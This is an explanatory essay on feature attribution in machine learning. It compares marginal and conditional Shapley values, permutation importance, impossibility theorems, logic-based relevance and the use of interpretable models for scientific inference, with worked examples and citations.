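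The conditional values also depend on which columns are in the table. Income gets the full 1 without the rent column but only 0.6 with it, even though the model ignores rent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal Shapley value was zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important.

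### The argument for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined v with conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so their software treated the features as independent and they presented this as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that treating the features as independent is correct and that the original definition was wrong. They warn other researchers against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

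Their argument distinguishes an applicant's actual income from the number entered into the program. Actual incomes and rents may have common causes, or one may affect the other. Inside the program, only the entries affect the output. If we overwrite the income entry, the rent entry stays as it was, so the average output after do(income entry = 1) is the marginal average, which uses rents from all applicants. We can compute it without knowing how actual incomes and rents are causally related.

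This is why many papers call marginal Shapley values "interventional". The name is misleading, since the intervention changes the income in a data record and not the person's actual income. Janzing and colleagues say they mean only the causal relations of the technical system. They also credit Datta and colleagues, who proposed a related measure of input influence in 2016, with having all of these ideas at least implicitly before SHAP appeared.

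On this view, the 0.4 for rent is a mistake. Janzing and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on linear models, some fitted to smartphone sensor data. They took each feature's correct attribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean, and marginal Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments could hardly have come out differently. The argument about the program's inputs therefore can't rely on them, but I think it holds without them as long as the question is what the program responds to.

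### The argument for conditional values

Aas and colleagues argue that v should be the score we expect when we know only some of the features. If we know only the rent, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.8, and guessing 0 ignores information we have. They therefore modified Kernel SHAP to estimate how the absent features are distributed given the present ones, which is the kind of change Janzing's group rejects. In a simulation with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all their variants were more accurate than the original once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

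This experiment has the same weakness in reverse. Aas and colleagues computed the "true" Shapley values from the conditional definition, so they showed that the original software estimates conditional values badly, but not whether anyone should want conditional values.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason for wanting conditional values. Computing marginal values requires running the model on inputs that combine some features from one case with the rest from another. With pictures of handwritten digits, the result is often a scatter of pixels that resembles no digit. The training data doesn't constrain what a model does with such inputs, and a complicated model may behave erratically on them.

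To test how much this matters, they generated data with 20 features, in which 1% of the cases were outliers because their first five features broke the usual correlations. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy. They counted an explanation as correct if it gave those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal values failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Because the standard is based on how the outliers arose, the test measures whether an explanation fits the data. A marginal value could fail it while correctly describing what the model does with spliced inputs.

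Two models can also agree on every real case and still have different marginal values. If rent and income were perfectly correlated, a score equal to income and a score equal to rent would be the same for every applicant. The marginal method would assign all the credit to income in the first model and to rent in the second, while the conditional method would split it equally in both.

A developer could exploit this to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but the marginal Shapley value of sex was now zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

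The zero correctly describes what happens when someone overwrites the entry for sex, but it is no help to a woman whom both networks treat the same way. However, conditional values can raise suspicion where there may be no reason for it. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, imagine a court that predicts reoffending only from whether a convict has offended before, in a population where this is correlated with race. The conditional method gives race some of the credit. They think the convict should get an explanation that gives race none, to show that the model has no racial bias. Others might reply that a model can be biased through a correlated feature. The conditional value can't settle this, because race can get the same credit whether the model uses it directly, reconstructs it from other features,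 or uses something relevant that happens to be correlated with it.

### Pregnant men and permutation importance

Permutation importance, partial dependence plots and ICE curves overwrite a feature without regard to the others, so they can produce spliced inputs, as Shapley values can. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They suspect that counterfactual explanations have a similar problem but didn't investigate it.

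Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the right order for random forests, neural networks and linear models. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. For the forests and the neural networks, these two ranked above the other three with the same weight, and often above the ninth. The ranking for the linear models was still right.

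A smaller simulation shows where the extra importance comes from. The outcome depends only on x1, but x2 is strongly correlated with x1, so the data lie close to a diagonal line and almost no case combines a high x1 with a low x2. When Hooker and Mentch gave a random forest such a combination, each tree predicted the average outcome near one end of the line or the other, depending on whether it had split on x1 or x2. The forest's output therefore varied with x2 in the corners where there were almost no data. Shuffling x2 moves many cases into those corners, which increases the error and makes x2 appear important. The predictions of different neural networks also diverged more as the inputs moved farther from the data.

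The resulting importance accurately describes the forest, whose predictions do change with x2 in the corners, but not the process that generated the data. It is irrelevant to anyone who will use the forest only on realistic cases.

Hooker and Mentch recommend either drawing a feature's new values from its distribution given the other features, or removing or shuffling the feature and training a new model. In their simulations these measures largely agreed, and all of them gave correlated features less importance. On a data set of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by the usual permutation measure but low after retraining, presumably because other features carried much the same information. Fisher and colleagues' objection to comparing two models also applies to retraining.

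In the lender example, suppose the outcome equals the score. Swapping incomes among all applicants raises the average squared error from 0 to 2. Swapping them only among applicants with the same rent raises it to 0.72, which is 2 × (1 − 0.8²). The importance of rent is zero either way. So conditioning gives rent, which the model doesn't use, credit in a Shapley value but not in permutation importance. This is because the Shapley value includes the order in which we learn the rent before the income, when the rent tells us something about the score, while permutation importance measures only what a feature adds when all the others are already known.

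### Two applications and two winners

Some critics have concluded that Shapley values don't suit the task. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues as suggesting that having two approaches is an irreconcilable problem. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values because these values credit features the model doesn't use, but they also criticize averaging over data in general. In an example that Janzing and colleagues discuss, the model adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. If the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second is 2 in 10%, then when both are 2, the first gets a credit of 0.1 and the second 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi think this violates symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues find it sensible because a value further from its average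 does more to explain why the prediction is unusual.

Chen and colleagues defend both kinds of Shapley value and argue that the choice should depend on the application. Their first example is bank lending, for which they trained a logistic regression to predict default, using a large set of loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant they ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further when the features were ranked by marginal Shapley values.

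This result was almost certain because the model is linear in the log odds, so a feature's marginal value is exactly the amount by which the log odds change when the feature is set to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal values mean more than it tests them. It also changes entries one at a time, whereas an applicant who really earned more would probably change in other ways too.

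For the second application, which concerns the world, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to select a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. At every position in the ranking, ordering the genes by conditional values had recovered more of the 40 than ordering them by marginal values.

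Neither method was guaranteed to win here. If the Lasso drops a gene that matters and keeps a correlated one that doesn't, the dropped gene's marginal value is zero, but its conditional value still gives it some credit. The gene that doesn't matter also gets credit, so the ranking can suggest genes to test in the laboratory but can't identify which gene in a correlated group is the cause. Switching to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, had a similar benefit. When Chen's group used marginal values for both models, the elastic net recovered more of the genes than the Lasso did. Fitting it took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

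The phrase "true to the data" claims too much for conditional values. Michiels and colleagues object that these values are true to the data and the model together, and that a model may have missed some of the real relations. In the lender example, the calculation used the correlation between income and rent and the formula for the score, but no record of who repaid. The conditional values would therefore still be 0.6 and 0.4 if income had nothing to do with repayment.

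Conditional Shapley values describe the outcome only when the model describes it accurately. Frye and colleagues show that if a model's outputs equal the true probabilities of the outcome given all the features, the conditional v(S) is the true probability given the features in S. The Shapley values then measure how well each feature predicts the outcome. To check this, they predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, training a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The average gain in accuracy from adding a drug agreed with the conditional Shapley values for a single forest.

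### The model, the system and the missing third question

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, proposes that the two camps are answering different questions, and that neither way of filling in features is better in general. Someone asking about the model can usually treat the features as independent and try any inputs, including artificial ones. But if the question is about the system that the model predicts, they can't ignore how its parts depend on each other, because changing one may change others. Jack therefore needs marginal values to investigate his suspicion about race, and a method that accounts for these dependencies to investigate whether the algorithm has found a new marker of the disease, as he hopes.

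This explains much of the dispute. Janzing's group treats credit for an unused feature as an error because they are asking about the program, while Chen's group welcomes such credit when searching for genes. Conditional values still can't answer every question about the system, because they can reveal associations but not causes.

Rent and income might be correlated because people with higher incomes choose more expensive homes, because living in an expensive district gives people access to better-paid jobs, or because large cities raise both. The correlation could be 0.8 in all three cases, and the conditional value of rent would then be 0.4 in each. But moving someone to a more expensive home would raise their income only in the second case.

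Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that conditional values rest on association, but one of their examples shows how easy it is to read them causally. A model predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate alone, and heart rate is correlated with obesity. They think a good explanation should give obesity some of the credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and so the predicted risk. That may well be true, but the conditional value would be the same if a lack of exercise caused both obesity and the high heart rate, and losing weight by dieting did not lower the heart rate.

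Watson lists a third way to fill in absent features, using the values they would take if someone intervened on the present ones. This requires causal knowledge, which some versions of Shapley values, such as *cc-Shapley* (2026), incorporate. Sarpong and Commey say that mistaking attributions for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

### Combining or replacing the two choices

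Michiels and colleagues try to spare users the choice by splitting each conditional value into two parts: the effect of entering the feature's value while the unknown features stay as they were, and the effect of what that value implies about the unknown features. In the lender example, the 0.4 for rent comes entirely from what rent implies about income, while the 0.6 for income comes entirely from entering its value.

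The split shows that the model doesn't use rent, and the convict in the court example would want to know the same thing about race. But the split doesn't recover the marginal values. Income's direct part is 0.6, even though the score depends only on income, because in one of the two orders most of the income can already be inferred from the rent. By the standard that Michiels's group set for the court example, the convict's record should have received the full 1.

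A recent proposal leaves Shapley values aside and changes the shuffling. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, want to avoid impossible records such as retired children. Rudin, who helped develop the earlier measure of model reliance, is one of the authors. One of their methods works as follows:

1. Replace each feature's values with normal scores, which keep the order of the cases but follow a bell curve.
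2. Predict the chosen feature's scores from those of the other features.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to the original units.

The shuffled values stay within the range of the recorded ones. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features depend on each other as they would in a multivariate normal distribution. A second method generates the new scores with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations. A third moves each case only to the edges of a narrow interval around its recorded value.

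Borgonovo and colleagues report that their measures identify the variables that matter in the data-generating process much better than unrestricted shuffling does. That is a standard for explanations of the world, and an auditor should be careful with it. Suppose a score depended on income alone, and the correlation between income and rent were 0.99. Shuffling only the part of income that rent can't predict would raise the squared error by 0.04, compared with 2 for an unrestricted shuffle, so the score would appear to hardly depend on income.

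## How reliably do the methods show what a model does?

An auditor who only cares about how a lender's model scores applicants doesn't need to consider how the model relates to the world. The model is a fixed function that she can query as often as she likes. But even a perfectly computed attribution can mislead her about how the model behaves. For instance, income can have a positive attribution even when a slightly higher income would not raise the applicant's score.

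### Opposite models with the same attribution

Suppose two lenders each use a model that scores applicants on income alone. One applicant earns £50,000, and the reference data consist of two people, who earn £20,000 and £80,000. The table gives each model's score at five incomes, and the scores follow straight lines between those points.

| Income | £20,000 | £45,000 | £50,000 | £55,000 | £80,000 |
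|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 40 |
| Model B | 40 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 |

With only one feature, the Shapley value is the applicant's score minus the average score in the reference data, which is 50 − 40 = 10 for both models. But raising the applicant's income entry by £1,000 would raise the score by a point under model A and lower it by a point under model B. The Shapley value also depends on scores at incomes far from the applicant's. If both models gave the two reference people 60 instead of 40, it would be −10, even though the scores for incomes near £50,000 would be the same.

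In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem remains however the attributions are interpreted. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the input being explained.

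Conditional Shapley values lack linearity when features are correlated. In the earlier example with income and rent, income got 0.6 instead of the 1 it would get alone. Conditional values can still have the same problem, though, because with a single feature they equal the marginal values, so models A and B again get the same attribution.

The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature moves within a small range around its current value and the others stay fixed. Someone who sees only the attributions has to choose between two answers, such as "rising" and "falling". Bilodeau and colleagues consider the probability that she is right when the output rises and the probability that she is right when it falls, each for the model on which she does worst. They prove that these two probabilities add up to at most 1. She could reach a total of 1 without the attributions, by tossing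 a coin (0.5 and 0.5) or by always answering "rising" (1 and 0).

The proof constructs pairs of models like A and B. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both, because we can change the function elsewhere until the average produces that attribution. Any rule the auditor applies to the number 10 gives the same answer for A and B, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

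This requires reference data outside the small range and a family of models flexible enough to change slope. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify, but linear models don't, and anyone who knows a feature's average can recover its coefficient in a linear model from its attribution. Sarpong and Commey summarize the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That seems to be a misreading, since SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the attributions.

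Bilodeau and colleagues argue in two ways that their worst-case result over all possible models is relevant to the models people train. First, they describe a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, for which the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope more than a quarter of the time. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 test cases, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded which direction gave the higher average output, and checked whether the attribution predicted it. In a second task, they checked whether the size of the attribution predicted how sensitive the output was to the feature.

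SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. On the tabular data, LIME and plain gradients (the model's slopes at the input) sometimes did much better, probably because they too describe the model close to the input. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. I would give the image results less weight because each feature was a single pixel, and few people want to know what one pixel does.

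The attribution of 10 is still correct, because the applicant's score is 10 points above the reference average under both models. But it doesn't determine how a small change would affect the score.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes a different limit, which applies to much simpler functions. It proves that separate attributions can't represent certain functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions for whole groups instead. In the first coin game, for example, a third number for the two coins together would remove the linear fit's error.

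### Asking the model directly

A single query at £51,000 distinguishes model A from model B. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly, then evaluating the model at enough points to answer it.

They work this out for testing whether an output responds to a feature at all. Suppose we know a limit on how steeply the model can change. If the output differs by some minimum amount anywhere in the range, it must also differ over a stretch around that point. A random query lands in that stretch with at least some probability q, so n queries find the difference with probability at least 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The test never reports a change when there is none.

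One example is an X-ray classifier that might be using a ten-pixel watermark. If changes of up to 5% in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 queries would detect this with over 90% probability, provided the model's slope is at most 1. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this brute-force method quickly becomes impractical for larger groups. It also requires a limit on the slope, which someone who can only query the model may not know.

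People read attributions as answers to such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials whose researchers interpreted a Shapley value close to zero as meaning that a criterion had no effect on the survival measure. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because the proof needs features that take more than a few values and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. But a Shapley value of zero can mislead about yes-or-no features too.

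### When an irrelevant coin gets the credit

Work based on formal logic defines importance differently. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

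In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (explainable AI), Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give a two-feature example that we can restate as a new coin game. If the first coin lands heads, the game pays 3. If it lands tails, the game pays 4 for heads on the second coin and 0 for tails. Both coins have landed heads, so the output is 3. The first coin is sufficient for this output, and the second is irrelevant because turning it over would still leave the output at 3.

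The Shapley calculation needs four averages:

- With neither coin known, v(∅) = (0 + 4 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5.
- With only the first coin known, v({1}) = 3.
- With only the second known, v({2}) = (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5.
- With both known, v({1,2}) = 3.

The first coin adds 0.5 if we reveal it first and −0.5 if we reveal it second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second coin adds 1 if we reveal it first and 0 if we reveal it second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The second coin therefore gets all the credit, even though it is irrelevant. The coins are independent, so this can't result from how the method treats correlated features.

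How serious this problem is depends on what the outputs represent. Huang and Marques-Silva treat 0, 3 and 4 as class labels. If the labels stood for three diseases, their averages would be meaningless, and nobody should compute Shapley values from them. The averages make sense if the outputs are amounts in pounds, but under the definition of relevance, a change from 3 to 4 counts the same as a change from 3 to 0.

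*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an earlier example that avoids this difficulty because its output is only yes or no. The example can be thought of as an alarm that rings if it is armed and exactly one of its three sensors has tripped. Suppose the alarm is armed but silent because no sensor has tripped. Whether it is armed is then irrelevant, yet being armed has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each sensor.

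The values do have a sensible interpretation. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the alarm rings with probability 3/16. Learning that it is armed doubles this to 3/8, and learning that the sensors are untripped then lowers it to zero. A careful reader would take the positive sign to mean that being armed pushed towards ringing. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because being armed plays no part in either keeping the alarm silent or making it ring. They also report functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose value has the same sign.

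To find out how common such cases are, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of these functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value (ignoring the sign) than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. Of the roughly one million function-input pairs, about 10% had this problem, and in 0.2% an irrelevant feature ranked above all others. We don't know how well these rates carry over to trained models, which are not random truth tables. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that such cases exist for any number of yes-or-no features, but not how common they are in practice.

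Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the method was never meant to measure relevance in this sense. It gives a feature zero if the feature makes no difference in any combination, and the second coin makes a difference when the first shows tails. Janzing and colleagues, who defended marginal values, likewise took the purpose to be explaining why a prediction deviates from the average. On that reading, 0.5 is correct, but it doesn't measure relevance in the earlier sense. I find this a convincing defence of the formula, but it doesn't help a user who takes a high value to mean that the feature secured the prediction.

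The critics themselves now blame the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem entirely to averaging predictions, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a value function based on sufficiency. In its simplest form, this function would assign 1 to a set of features that is sufficient and 0 to any other set. The first coin would then get 1 and the second 0. The three sensors would get a third each, and being armed would get 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires that a feature get zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

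Sufficiency is hard to prove because it must hold for every possible input, including ones that never occur in practice, and fifty yes-or-no features already have about 10¹⁵ combinations. The programs that prove it for larger models use automated logical reasoning about the model's structure, so query access is usually not enough.

### Disagreement between methods and between runs

The methods answer different questions, so we should expect them to disagree on real models. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's team compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. It ignores units, so the disagreement can't come from one method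 reporting slopes and another reporting squared errors. But the median doesn't show which pairs of methods disagree, or whether they disagree about the top features or only about the unimportant ones.

Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that even very similar methods for finding counterfactuals suggest clearly different changes, and that no method is best on all the usual criteria. He recommends running several methods and discarding any counterfactual that another one beats on every criterion.

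Asking people which explanation they prefer doesn't show which one is faithful to the model. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of an image classifier's decisions about well-known animals. There was a clear overall winner, but some choices were strongly correlated with the body parts that people expected to matter, such as a zebra's stripes. If a network recognised zebras by the grass around them, a faithful explanation would highlight the grass, and people might well prefer a different one.

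Testing explanations on models whose workings are already known is more informative. In experiments by Guidotti that Stefanowski cites, explanation methods left out relevant features and gave others the wrong weights. Such tests are uncommon. Stefanowski also cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, of which only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in any depth.

Random sampling can also make a single method's results vary from one run to the next. In the first coin game, suppose a program draws m random orders of the coins and averages the first coin's contributions, which are 10 or 15 points. The average has a standard error of 2.5/√m points, which is 0.5 after 25 orders and 0.25 after 100. Approximation error may be substantial in practice. Marques-Silva and Huang mention experiments in which the SHAP software's results had little or no correlation with exact Shapley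 values.

More sampling does not help if the answer depends on a setting, as LIME's slopes depend on the width of the neighbourhood. Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines around one point of a curve and got a positive, zero or negative slope depending on the width. Each slope could have a tiny standard error. To warn the user, the software would have to report how the slope changes with the width, as well as how well the line fits.

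### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. Some philosophers of machine learning want explanations to meet this standard. They complain that the most popular software doesn't estimate how often its explanations are wrong.

To apply this standard to the two lenders, suppose the claim is that the score rises with income near £50,000. An attribution of 10 is no evidence for this, since model B has the same attribution and its score falls. A query at £51,000 is a much better test because it would have shown the claim to be false if the model were B. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that reading an attribution is never a severe test for the questions and models it covers. Tests by outsiders are especially valuable because whoever builds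 a model can manipulate the explanations that others get from it.

A severe test needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and "income mattered most" is too vague for that. Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro and colleagues, produces more definite claims. An anchor is a rule, such as "if the income is above £40,000 and there are no missed payments, the model approves the loan", and a minimum probability that the rule holds for inputs near the one in question. Anyone who can query the model can check the rule on new inputs drawn from the same neighbourhood. The rule's conditions are sufficient only in a statistical sense, so it may have exceptions that a logical proof would have ruled out.

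### Several questions about one model

Although the model is well defined, "explain the model" does not specify what to find out about it. In the second coin game, when both coins show heads, someone with a complete table of outputs could still ask three reasonable questions about which coin matters.

| Question | First coin | Second coin |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity nearby: what happens to the output of 3 if this coin turns over? | It becomes 4 | It stays at 3 |
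| Dependence overall: how does the average output change from tails to heads? | From 2 to 3 | From 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Logical sufficiency: does this coin alone guarantee the output? | Yes | No |

The second coin matters more over all tosses but doesn't matter at all for this one. All six answers are true of the same function, so an explanation that gives only one row could be accurate and still mislead someone who wanted another.

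The first and third questions have the same answer here, but their answers can differ in other cases. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a steady job or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Removing just one of them from her record doesn't change the decision, so the output is not sensitive to either feature alone, even though each is sufficient for approval.

This could matter for Jack, who suspects that his race influenced his diagnosis. His race and something else in his record might each be sufficient for the diagnosis. If the company changed only the entry for race and reran the algorithm, it could truthfully report that the diagnosis stayed the same, and Jack would not learn that his race alone would have been enough.

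## What can explaining a model show about associations in the world?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how students' language skills relate to their maths skills. She trains a neural network to predict maths grades and then explains the network. Unlike an auditor, who studies the network itself, she is studying the students, so an explanation helps her only if it is also true of them.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this researcher Laura and argue that work on explanation methods often conflates her aim with the auditor's. An auditor is sceptical of a model because she has legal, ethical or factual standards to check it against. She may even want to know what it does with impossible inputs. Laura hopes to learn something new from the model, so she has to trust it, and she can only use the properties that correspond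 to something in the schools. The two aims still depend on each other. Freiesleben and colleagues advise scientists to draw conclusions from a model only after several rounds of auditing and improving it.

### Laura's two models

Laura's data come from two Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. She first fits a straight line with one feature, the grade in Portuguese:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

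Both coefficients describe the students. A student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55 has an expected maths grade of 10.46, and each extra point in Portuguese is associated with another 0.77 points in maths (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). This interpretation is only as reliable as the assumption that the relationship is linear.

Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the features. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, although some of this gain may come from the extra features rather than the network's flexibility. None of the network's weights corresponds to anything in the schools. A large weight may raise or lower the predicted grade, depending on all the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore think that Laura should interpret the whole function, rather than the individual weights, as a representation of the students.

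### What the best possible predictor would tell us

Statistical decision theory specifies what a whole model can represent. Take all students with the same features x. Their maths grades Y still vary, around an average of E[Y | X = x]. If a model predicts the number a for all of them, its expected squared error is

Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − a)².

The first term doesn't depend on the prediction a, and the second is zero when a equals the average. The optimal predictor under squared error is therefore m(x) = E[Y | X = x]. This function describes the students, and the network approximates it.

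Which fact the optimal predictor gives depends on the loss. With absolute errors, it gives the median outcome for students with these features, and if the loss only counts wrong classifications, it gives the most common class. Freiesleben and colleagues use the optimal predictor m to rule out questions, because if even m can't help answer a question, a trained model can't either.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a feature affects only the spread of the outcome. Suppose two teachers' maths grades both average 10, but one teacher gives everybody close to 10 and the other gives anything from 5 to 15. The grades depend on the teacher, but the optimal predictor under squared error ignores the teacher. The teacher's permutation importance would therefore be zero, however much data was available.

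### From the question to a curve with error bars

Freiesleben and colleagues propose a five-step procedure. The first step is to formalise the question. Laura wants to know what maths grade Y to expect from students with a given Portuguese grade X_p, which she can write as E[Y | X_p].

The second step is to show that the optimal predictor can answer this. The predictor uses all the features, while the question mentions only one, so Laura has to average over the others:

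E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p].

The average on the right is taken over the other features as they occur among students with that Portuguese grade. Suppose that three quarters of the students with a 14 in Portuguese study little and have an expected maths grade of 11, and one quarter study a lot and have an expected grade of 15. The answer for a 14 is then 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 15 = 12. An ordinary partial dependence plot would use the study habits of all students instead. If half of all students study a lot, it gives 13, which is not the expected maths grade of students with a 14 in Portuguese. The question can therefore be answered, or is *identifiable*, only if we know something about how the features occur together.

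Next, Laura needs a rule that computes an answer from any model, and the correct answer from the optimal model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this rule a property descriptor. Her descriptor is the calculation she has just done, with her network in place of m. It produces a conditional partial dependence plot, also known as an M-plot. They require the descriptor to be continuous, so that a model close to the optimal one gives an answer close to the correct one.

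The fourth step is to estimate the curve from the data. Few students have exactly the same Portuguese grade, so Laura adds six copies of her data with this grade shifted up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. She then averages the network's predictions for all records with a given grade. She justifies the shifts by arguing that students have good and bad days and teachers grade inconsistently. This is a judgement about schools rather than something in the data, and a reader who thinks three points is too much would draw a slightly different curve. In Laura's curve, the expected maths grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17.

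The last step is to quantify the error, which has two parts:

- *Model error* is the difference between the curve for the optimal predictor and the curve for Laura's network, if she could calculate both perfectly.
- *Estimation error* is the difference between the perfectly calculated curve for her network and the one she gets from a finite set of records.

Averaging over more records reduces the estimation error, but it doesn't change the model error unless Laura also uses those records for training. The expected squared model error is the squared bias plus the variance. The bias is how far off the curve is on average over many possible training sets, and the variance is how much the curve changes from one training set to the next. Laura can estimate the variance by resampling her data, retraining the network and comparing the curves, although this may underestimate it.

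To get a confidence band for the true curve, Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that the models it produces equal the optimal predictor on average over training sets. They call this assumption strong and untestable. Suppose it fails because the true relationship is curved and the algorithm can only fit straight lines. With a lot of data, the algorithm produces almost the same line every time, and the band becomes very narrow around the wrong answer. Many algorithms are biased on purpose, because a little bias can reduce the variance enough to lower the overall error.

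With this assumption, the bands are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few students. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model error. A plot that showed only the estimation error would therefore make Laura much too confident.

Laura could answer her question without a network. Her data contain both grades, so she could average the maths grades of students with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to calculate the answer. That seems to be the case here, so the example illustrates the procedure better than the need for it. They recommend a model when features are easy to collect and outcomes are not, for instance because the outcomes lie in the future. If Laura had Portuguese grades and questionnaires from thousands of students who had not yet taken the maths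 exam, the network could estimate the missing grades. A model is also more necessary for questions about many features at once, since hardly any two students share all of them. With or without a model, the answer is an association, which doesn't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve maths grades.

### Importance for the outcome

The same reasoning applies to importance measures. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a software package for such measures, distinguishes three things that an importance measure could describe: one fitted model, a learning algorithm (how much its models rely on a feature on average when trained on new samples of the same size), or the data-generating process. For the data-generating process, the relevant function is the optimal predictor. Nobody has it, so analysts approximate it with the strongest model they can build, for example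 by combining several kinds of model.

Burk and colleagues describe a general framework for importance at this level, developed by Williamson and colleagues. It compares how well the outcome can be predicted with and without a feature, refitting the model each time. The retrained coin models were an example. Fisher and colleagues' objection to comparing two models does not apply here, because the resulting errors are meant to describe the game, not either model.

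Ewald and colleagues distinguish whether a feature helps to predict the outcome on its own from whether it still helps once other features are known. In their example, a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease may want to know which ones are associated with the disease, or whether she needs to measure a particular one if she already has the others. According to them, a single importance score cannot be used to answer both questions.

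Two small examples show how much the answers can differ. In the first, the outcome equals an applicant's income, and rent has a correlation of 0.8 with income, as in the lender example. In the second, which Ewald and colleagues use, the outcome is 1 if two fair coins land differently and 0 if they land the same way. The table shows how much each feature reduces the smallest possible squared error.

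| | On its own | Once the other feature is known |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.36 |
| Rent | 0.64 | 0 |
| Either of the two coins | 0 | 0.25 |

Rent is a useful predictor only for someone who doesn't know the income. When an outcome depends on whether two tossed coins match, neither coin alone helps predict it, because the other is equally likely to match or not, but together they determine it.

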